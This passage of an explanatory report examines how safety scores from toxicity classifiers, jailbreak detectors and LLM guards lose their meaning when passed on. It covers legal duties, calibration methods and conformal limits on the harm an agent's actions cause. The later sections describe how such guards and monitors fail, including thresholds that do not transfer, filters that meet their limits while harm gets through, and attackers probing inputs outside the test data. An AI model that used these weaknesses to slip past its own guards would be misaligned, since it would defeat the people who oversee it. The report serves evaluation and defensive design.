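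A correct accuracy figure can still mislead a deployer if harm is much rarer in its traffic than in the provider's test set, as with the precision of OpenAI's jailbreak detector. The AI Act requires the instructions to describe known circumstances that may affect accuracy, and the prevalence of harm is an obvious one. If the provider also states the detection rate and false-alarm rate, the deployer can estimate precision for its own traffic, assuming those rates are the same there.

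The logging rule is similarly broad. For most systems, the Act requires logs to support tasks such as identifying risks and monitoring the system after release, but it doesn't list the required fields. Providers could reasonably disagree about whether they must store the threshold and model version with every score. The standards may settle this before December 2027.

The Act also covers some uses that a system's developer didn't intend. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. An employer that used a toxicity classifier made for comment sections to reject job applicants based on their old posts would therefore have to document the accuracy of a model it didn't train. The original developer normally has to help with information, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn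 its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service could therefore leave the employer fully responsible for the system without much of the information it needs.

### A pass mark for card payments

Some rules go further and set the cutoff score. PCI DSS, the security standard that organisations handling payment cards must follow, requires them to scan their systems for known software flaws at least once every three months. The card industry's PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, explains in *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans* that an external scan generally fails if it finds any flaw scoring 4.0 or higher on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

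FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures the severity of a flaw and "should not be used alone to assess risk". The base score doesn't take into account whether criminals are exploiting the flaw or what the affected computer does. An organisation can add both to get a result closer to risk, but public databases typically supply only the base score.

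A flaw that scores 3.9 can therefore pass even if thieves are exploiting it this week, while one that scores 4.1 fails even if nobody has ever exploited it. Failing the second flaw isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may become dangerous later. The pass mark is also practical, because a scanner can apply it to every shop in the same way and a shop can't argue its way past it.

The PCI Security Standards Council considers more than the score. Some findings, such as default passwords, cause an automatic failure whatever their score. In 2012, the Council also told scanning companies not to fail an organisation over flaws that could only take a system offline, because such an attack wouldn't expose card data. Scanning companies can apply this exception because FIRST requires anyone who publishes a CVSS score to include its components, which include separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity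 and availability. A stored toxicity score of 0.86 has no such components, so nobody could later use it to exempt the cases that don't matter for a particular purpose.

The PCI cutoff stays at 4.0 even though the CVSS scale has changed. Qualys' *PCI Pass/Fail Criteria* describes a service that uses CVSS version 2.0. Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* describes one that uses version 3.1, and older versions only when there is no newer score. POODLE, a 2014 flaw in an old encryption protocol, scores 4.3 in version 2.0 and 3.4 in version 3.1. On the score alone, a shop with this flaw would fail a scan that uses version 2.0 and pass one that uses version 3.1.

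Version 4.0 shows how much judgement goes into such a boundary. Its developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and ranked them with the Elo formula used for chess players, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. The ranking did not set boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, so five members of a working group of more than 30 marked where they thought the boundaries should be, and the group used the averages. It kept version 3's number ranges for compatibility, so "medium" still begins at a score of 4.0. If card scans move to version 4.0 and keep their cutoff at that score, the pass mark will depend on where those five people put the boundary between low and medium.

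### When producing a score is itself a decision

The makers of a score often argue that they only provide information and that their customers make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held about her and to delete some entries. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation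 (GDPR).

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court found that SCHUFA's score could meet all three conditions. "Decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability of repayment, and SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it.

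The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally lacks the information. Under the judgment, SCHUFA may produce such scores only if an exception in Article 22 applies: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether Germany's law on scoring meets the conditions.

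The judgment doesn't specify how heavily a customer must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took the strength of reliance from the Wiesbaden court's description. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants below a cutoff and another refuses 60% after looking at their income. The score probably counts as a decision at the first bank and may not at the second, although the agency sends both the same number. An agency can't work out its legal duties without knowing what its customers do, and it might not know about everyone who relies on its scores.

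Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says the SCHUFA ruling extended Article 22 of the GDPR to service providers that generate a score or probability value. The ruling probably doesn't cover most safety scores. It concerns a prediction about a person, while a toxicity classifier scores a piece of text, and hiding one comment may not affect its author significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A fraud score that leads a marketplace to close a seller's account is a closer parallel. But SCHUFA was a controller, meaning that it decided why and how to use personal data. A vendor that scores accounts only on a marketplace's instructions would normally be a processor, which leaves the main responsibility with the marketplace.

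### What the score maker has to explain

The Court returned to credit scores in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score showing very good credit standing. The company said it had given certain data about her equal weight, which didn't explain why the operator had received the opposite result.

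Under the full judgment, on the legal database BAILII, people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. If the customer's real profile differed from the one she received, she can ask for the real one, and the company must explain the difference. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, suggests it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

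Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore can't keep a general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

An explanation of the score may still not explain the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that one fewer unpaid bill would have raised her score from 590 to 630, she would still need to know the operator's cutoff to tell whether 630 would have got her the contract. The judgment concerns what the score maker must disclose, not how the operator chose its threshold or whether that threshold suited a €10 contract. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the system's user (the deployer) when a decision based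 on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, significantly affects them.

The Court's approach also gives an individual little chance to discover that a score is badly calibrated. An expert in the Austrian case wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give the customer the scores it had produced with the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check her own. The Court instead allows an authority or court to examine other people's data where necessary. Even a list of scores wouldn't show whether they predicted missed payments without a record of who missed them.

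Regulators in Austria and Hamburg applied the principles of the SCHUFA judgment to other companies in the credit and financial sectors in 2025 decisions, according to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen. SCHUFA has introduced a simpler score and a free online account where people can see their data. PwC Legal links these changes to concerns that grew after the two judgments.

In September 2025, the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from using one complainant's data to calculate and pass on scores for automated decisions without that person's consent. Because the ban depends on how customers use the score, KSV1870 has to find out how a customer will use it before it can know whether it may send it.

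## Ways to keep a score tied to its meaning

The accuracy of a safety score depends on the recipient, as does KSV1870's right to pass on a score, so a vendor alone can't guarantee that accuracy. Several fixes help a score keep more of its meaning when it is passed on. All of them have drawbacks, and sometimes the number by itself is good enough.

### The case for a single number

However much information a program has about a comment, it eventually has to publish it or hold it back, and a single number is a cheap way to decide. Roitman describes a hate-speech detection test by Paschalides and colleagues that included decision models, which answer a fixed question with probabilities instead of text. On one test set, the best hosted decision model came within 1.6 points of the best commercial language model's average F1 and cost about 97% less to run.

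A fixed classifier is also more consistent than a group of people. Vidgen and colleagues' five experienced annotators disagreed widely about the same tweets. A classifier may be wrong about many of them, but it gives the same tweet the same verdict every time. Researchers can also test it by changing one word and scoring the sentence again, which is how they found that Perspective treated "Tamilian" and "Californian" differently. That test is much harder to run on a moderator because the moderator remembers the first sentence.

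Credit scores show how valuable comparability can be. *Formulaic Transparency* (Bhidé, 2017) describes how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac moved from thick books of lending rules to scores in the mid-1990s. Fannie Mae wanted to cut the cost of making a mortgage by $1,000 and shorten the process from more than eight weeks to five days. Before FICO scores were common, each lender graded borrowers on its own scale, so investors had trouble comparing loans from different lenders.

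Bhidé argues that loans are easier to sell when lenders know less about borrowers. A lender that examines every borrower closely could keep the good loans and sell the bad ones, and investors who suspect this will pay less for all of them. A lender that looks only at the score has no private information to exploit. In this account, limited screening comes first and makes the sales possible, whereas the usual complaint is that selling loans makes lenders careless.

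His main evidence is that American rules encourage lenders to use standard scores for consumer loans, while European rules don't. In 2014, the value of European securities backed by mortgages and other loans was less than a fifth of the American total. American rules don't encourage standard scores for small-business loans, and those made up less than 1% of securitised debt in the US. The pattern fits his argument, but the two markets differ in many other ways.

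Bhidé accepts that relying on one score leads lenders to approve more bad loans and refuse more good ones. It is less clear how much better human judgement would do. He notes that about 9% of American credit card balances were more than 90 days overdue, while only about 2.5% of small-business loans, which lenders examine more closely, were more than 31 days overdue. But these are different loans to different borrowers, so the gap is weak evidence of the value of closer examination.

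He also warns that investors who all rely on FICO scores share the same risk. A company that uses one toxicity score on 50 forums can compare them easily, but the score will miss the same kinds of veiled threats on all 50.

### What a score record should contain

A vendor can keep these advantages while also sending a score record, a small set of fields that accompanies the score.

| Field | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
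|---|---|---|
| Status | Measured, unsupported, failed or timed out | Reading a missing score as zero |
| Score | 0.82, or empty if not measured | Averaging in scores that don't exist |
| Model version | Toxicity model 3.2 | Comparing scores across an update |
| Property | Probability that most annotators would call the comment toxic | Reading a probability as severity |
| Question | The exact prompt and answer options | Pooling scores from different prompts |
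| Population | English forum comments, 2% of them toxic | Using the score on other traffic |
| Calibration | 3 November 2026, 2,000 labelled comments | Trusting an outdated check |
| Permitted uses | Sorting a review queue, but not banning users | Off-label use |

Most of these fields are the same for millions of scores. The vendor can publish them once under an identifier and send only the status, the score and the identifier each time. A database then needs two more columns, and a program can block averaging of scores with different identifiers. The downstream system should add its own threshold and action to the log, since the vendor doesn't know them. The status needs its own field because many programs turn an empty value into 0.

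A score can depend on the exact question, even when the model and the input stay the same. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) gave a hosted decision model called Jev small invented populations with stated counts, so they could calculate the right answers. In one case, the probability of an event was 0.694. Jev returned 0.84 when they asked for the probability directly and 0.97 when they asked it to choose between the event and its opposite.

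Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for passing the case to someone else. A program should then answer only if it is at least 90% sure. It would pass the case on after the first score and answer after the second, with an expected penalty of 0.306. The form of the question changed the action in 32.8% of 1,000 cases. Roitman adds that an irrelevant extra option in a multiple-choice question can shift the scores of the other options by 3% to 12%, so the record should list the options too.

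Access control addresses a different problem, the undeclared consumer. If each downstream team needs its own key and has to state its purpose, the owner knows whom to warn before an update and can refuse an unsuitable use. But if approval takes two weeks, an engineer with a deadline may copy the scores from a log without the owner knowing. Access control also doesn't work for a model that anyone can download. Hartmann and colleagues want Perspective's successor to be open-source so that it can remain available without its maker. Nobody could then list all its users, though their copies wouldn't change without their knowledge.

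### Contracts and what they can promise

Roitman proposes that the team running a model publish a "probability contract" for downstream users. The contract states a limit on calibration error, the population the limit covers, how often the team checks it, and what happens if the model fails the check, such as sending every decision to a slower model. Roitman credits the idea to Chen and Li, whose narrower contract specifies the event, the available evidence, how the output maps to the event, and which probabilities must agree with each other.

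Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a tool that researchers could share. They include a citable version, a statement of what the tool measures and where it no longer applies, and a score that reflects how much people agree. If the tool lacks context, such as who is speaking to whom, it should report this instead of scoring the text as though context were irrelevant.

| Part of a score record | Roitman's contract | Chen and Li's contract | Hartmann and colleagues' requirements |
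|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | No | No | Yes |
| Property measured | No | Yes | Yes |
| Population or conditions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regular checks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Action after a failed check | Yes | No | Publish what changed |
| "Not measured" status | No | No | For missing context |
| Access control | No | No | No |

A vendor could combine the three lists fairly easily, but would find it harder to choose a promise that is meaningful when harm is rare. Roitman gives the example of limiting the average gap between the scores and the observed shares of harmful requests to 0.05. If 2% of requests are harmful, a model that scores every request 0 has a gap of only 0.02, so it would meet the contract without ever identifying a harmful request.

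A better contract would also require the model's decisions to beat a rule that ignores the input. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, tested 13 systems on questions with known answers, such as the chance of drawing a red token from a bag where 12 of 20 tokens are red. They applied several thresholds to the answers and counted how often the decision differed from the one the true probability would give. Three systems made worse decisions than a rule that ignores the input and treats all the options as equally likely, whichever form of question the researchers used.

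GPT-6 Luna's error rate depended on the form of the question. It got 0.1% of decisions wrong with yes-or-no questions and 16.5% wrong with multiple-choice questions, which was worse than the 13.9% for the rule that ignored the text. A contract that named only the model would cover both results.

Some calibration checks need no labeled data. If a model's scores for "toxic" and "not toxic" are both calibrated on the same comments, their averages must add up to 1, because every comment is one or the other. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a test in which Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. At least one of the three can't have been calibrated on that data, although Jev's documentation calls the model calibrated.

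Passing such a check proves little, since a model that answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question also passes. Chen and Li compared pairs of answers about the same event and found that the disagreement between the answers revealed only 11% to 52% of the average error, depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues also tried rescaling the yes-or-no answers to add up to 1, without using labels, and substituting them for the multiple-choice answers. This reduced the error for 10 of the 13 systems on the coloured tokens but increased it for five on questions about which people disagree. On those questions, a correction fitted to labelled examples helped.

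### Recalibrating on local labels

To recalibrate a score, a team labels a sample of its own traffic and fits a curve from the old scores to the observed shares of harmful items. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. If z is the model's raw value, the new probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

where a stretches or compresses the scale and b shifts it up or down. The base-rate correction used earlier is a special case. Moving from data that is half harmful to traffic that is 2% harmful means keeping a at 1 and setting b to ln(2/98), or −3.89. This turns a score of 0.7 into 4.5%, as before.

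Temperature scaling is a simpler method that adjusts only the slope, *a*. It can correct a model that is overconfident in both directions, but it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It therefore can't correct for a difference in prevalence, which is often the largest source of error in a safety score.

Isotonic regression, which Jigsaw used for Perspective, replaces Platt scaling's S-shaped curve with a series of steps that can only go up. Suppose a team labels 100 comments in each of four score bands and finds that, from the lowest band to the highest, 1%, 5%, 3% and 20% are toxic. The second and third bands are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 4%. Isotonic regression can fit unusual curves, but it needs more labels than Platt scaling and loses the order of the comments it merges. Neither method repairs a typical reward model, because the same reward can mean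 different things on different prompts and one curve can't fit them all.

Roitman recommends using 50 to 200 labelled examples to recalibrate a score in a new setting and says they typically close 80% to 90% of the calibration gap. That is too optimistic for rare harms. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 50 requests contains one harmful request on average, and 36% of samples that size contain none.

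The number of labels needed to measure an error rate r to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless examples, or roughly 30 hours of work at a minute per label. Measuring a detection rate of 90% to within five points takes only 138 harmful examples. But if 2% of requests are harmful, a team would have to label about 6,900 random requests to find them, which takes 115 hours. A platform that wants separate figures for five languages needs five times as many labels.

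A team can save some labelling work by sampling equal numbers of items from each score band, as Vidgen and colleagues did with tweets. This finds harmful items faster, because they are more common in the high bands. The team then has to weight each band by its share of real traffic, or it will greatly overestimate how common harm is.

Recalibration also goes out of date. Zhou and colleagues repeated their questions after about 11 days. In one of two new runs, the most accurate question format for one hosted system, d1-ultra, had changed from yes-or-no to multiple-choice, although the model's name was the same. Rescoring old labelled examples after each suspected update costs a team very little. But old examples can't show whether users have started to write differently, so the team also needs new labels from time to time.

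### Averaging over prompts

Another repair, for guards that respond to a prompt, is to ask the same question in several ways and average the scores. Weng and colleagues compared this average with the best single prompt, using the 15 prompts whose scores had varied so much. They calibrated both on one benchmark's training data, then tested them on that benchmark and another. The table shows the penalty for confident mistakes, where lower is better.

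| Average over seven models | Same benchmark | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 prompts, uncalibrated | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| One prompt, calibrated | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated | 0.566 | 0.651 |

The single prompt did better than the average across prompts for all seven models on familiar data, but the average did better for six of the seven on the other benchmark. A prompt that works well on one dataset may work poorly on the next, and averaging reduces the resulting error. For example, if one prompt gives an unsafe image a score of 0.01 and another gives it 0.81, their penalties are 4.6 and 0.2, or 2.4 on average. Averaging the scores first gives 0.41, which has a penalty of only 0.9.

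The gains on new data were small in absolute terms. A constant score equal to the share of unsafe items in the training data had a penalty of 0.685 on the other benchmark, barely worse than the single prompt's 0.680. Averaging didn't make thresholds transfer either. The calibrated average flagged 17.4% of safe inputs on that benchmark, against a target of 5%.

Using 15 prompts also takes 15 requests to the model for every input. Without calibration, going from one prompt to three typically achieved 60% of the improvement that came from going from one to 15, and going to seven achieved 83%. Three may be a sensible compromise for a guard that checks every message.

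Developers can also train a guard to give calibrated scores from the start, as Huang and colleagues did with ProbGuard. Across nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, its average calibration gap was 71.9% smaller than that of the best competing method. But ProbGuard needs the probabilities of the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens at each step, which many hosted models don't provide. A team would also still need human labels to check the verdicts of CalibEval, the model ProbGuard learned from.

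### One score for many users

Ordinary calibration can hide errors that matter to particular users. In this invented example, 1,000 comments on a platform have a score of 0.30.

| Language | Comments | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 280 | 35% |
| German | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for the platform as a whole, but a German forum that uses it would overestimate the risk by a factor of three.

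Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group on an agreed list, such as languages, topics or lengths of text. For every group g and every score v, it requires

| P(harmful, given score v and group g) − v | ≤ α

where α is a small permitted error. The groups may overlap, so a short German comment about politics counts in three of them. The probability refers to the population from which the team drew its labelled sample. If users develop new slang or the forum opens to a new country, the guarantee no longer applies, and it never covered groups that nobody put on the list.

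The guarantee takes a lot of data. Five languages and ten score bands make 50 combinations, so 100 labels for each would mean 5,000 labels, and the smaller languages have very few high-scoring comments to label. Companies have been slow to adopt multicalibration, partly because earlier methods didn't scale. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a faster method that a company uses in production and that beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live comparisons. This is good evidence that the method is practical on a platform with plenty of data, but the result may not carry over to a small forum, which has much less.

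Decision calibration is a weaker requirement that the score be right on average among the items each known user flags, and among the items that user lets through. Suppose 100 comments each have a 20% chance of being toxic, and the model gives half of them 0.10 and the other half 0.30. A user with a threshold of 0.05 flags them all and expects 20 to be toxic, which is correct. A user with a threshold of 0.25 flags 50 and expects 15 to be toxic, but the correct expectation is 10. The score is therefore decision-calibrated only for the first user. To provide this guarantee, a vendor has to know its users' thresholds, and users who haven't declared theirs aren't covered.

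Omniprediction aims to provide one score for users who weigh errors differently, even when the vendor doesn't know how they weigh them. Each user applies a simple rule to the score, based on their own weighing of errors, and should do nearly as well as with the best model from a stated class trained for that weighing. A forum that deletes comments and one that only warns commenters could then use the same score with different thresholds. Multicalibration over a rich enough list of groups provides this guarantee for a broad range of ways to weigh errors. But the users must all care about the same event, so an omnipredictor for toxicity gives no guarantee to a political scientist who wants to measure incivility.

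Without such a guarantee, a change that improves a score on average can make it worse for a particular user. Chen and Li analysed averaging a model's answers to two forms of the same question, which never increases the average squared error compared with picking one of the answers at random. In their case with a true probability of 0.694, the model's two answers, 0.84 and 0.97, average 0.905. That is just above the 0.90 limit, so the program answers, with an expected loss of 0.306. Picking one answer at random would have an expected loss of only 0.203, because half the time the program would pass the case on.

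### Limits on the harm that gets through

Some users care less about whether 0.8 means 80% than about how much harm their filter lets through. Conformal risk control sets a threshold to limit this, and it works even if the score is uncalibrated. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents. *CORA* (2026) uses it for agents that operate phone apps, where actions with a low enough risk score run automatically. A team labels n past actions as harmful or harmless and picks the highest threshold for which

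(harmful actions below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled actions and a limit α of 1%, at most nine harmful actions may fall below the threshold. The calculation adds 1 to the harmful count in case the next action is harmful, which gives (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%. The average rate of harmful actions that run is then at most 1%, provided that future and labelled actions could be shuffled together without changing the statistics.

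*CORA* says the limit means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But the formula counts all proposed actions, including those that the filter stops. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the filter lets 100 run, the limit allows ten of those 100 to be harmful, which is 10% of the actions that ran. A filter that stops nothing also meets the limit if only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful.

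An overall limit can also hide where the harm occurs. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and limit for each type of field in an agent's tool calls. The online shop could then set a much stricter limit for the account number in a refund than for the wording of a message. Each type of field would need its own labelled examples.

For a filter against attacks, a limit on the share of attacks missed is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) provides such a limit for guards that return only "block" or "allow" and so have no threshold to adjust. The method generates many versions of the guard's prompt and tests each on labelled attacks. From the versions whose missed-attack rate is below the limit with high confidence, it picks the one that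 lets through the most harmless requests.

To show with 95% confidence that a prompt misses at most 5% of attacks, a team needs 59 test attacks if the prompt catches them all, and more if it misses any. For a 1% limit, the minimum is 299. Testing 20 prompts raises the minimum for the 5% limit to 117, because one of the 20 might pass by luck. Jawad and colleagues' second method uses test results to rewrite prompts, but reveals those results only in a restricted form. Otherwise, the rewriting could fit the prompts to the particular test attacks and make them look safer than they are.

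On four datasets, the chosen prompts consistently stayed within the limit on new examples from the same data. This confirms that the statistics work, but attackers have every reason to try inputs that aren't in the data. Conformal methods also guarantee only an average over all traffic, so a filter can meet its overall limit and still do badly on one topic. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each kind of input is generally impossible with a finite sample.

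Sometimes no useful guarantee is available. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested 716 combinations of models and tasks, such as answering questions and extracting information. At strict error limits, only 7% to 11% qualified for a guarantee, depending on the statistical method. On a question-answering task where models were wrong 80% of the time, none qualified even with a limit of 20%. The paper didn't test safety filters, but the same problem applies to them. If a filter can't distinguish attacks from ordinary requests, it can meet a strict limit only by blocking nearly everything.

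### Several numbers instead of one

A vendor could also return several numbers, such as the probability of harm, its severity and how much people disagree. But many users would probably keep only one. Perspective offered scores for six attributes, yet Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers typically used only the toxicity score and turned it into a yes or no.

The user needs a single ranking or rule to make a decision, but it matters who creates it. Suppose one message has a 90% chance of being a mild insult and another has a 5% chance of containing weapon instructions. A wrapper that keeps only the highest score ranks the insult first. A platform that considers weapon instructions 100 times as bad can multiply each probability by a severity weight, 1 for the insult and 100 for the instructions, which gives 0.9 and 5. The platform still gets one number per message, but that number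 reflects its own priorities. The vendor couldn't have calculated it, because another platform would choose different weights.

More numbers don't always add information. Weng and colleagues tested whether the spread of scores across their 15 prompts could identify inputs a classifier should leave undecided. They compared it with a measure that uses only the average score and treats inputs near 0.5 as the most uncertain. Across settings that left up to half of the inputs undecided, using the average led to the fewest mistakes in 11 of 14 model-benchmark combinations, while using the spread did so in only two. In the hate-speech test that Roitman describes, splitting a definition into several questions improved results in only 20% of comparisons.

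Written reasons help a moderator answer an appeal, especially if they identify the words that triggered the flag. They are much less useful to a program, which can't sort them or compare them with a threshold, so most downstream systems will still use the number. A short list of fixed codes, such as "threat", "slur" or "context missing", is a reasonable compromise because a program can send each code to a different queue and a person can read it later.
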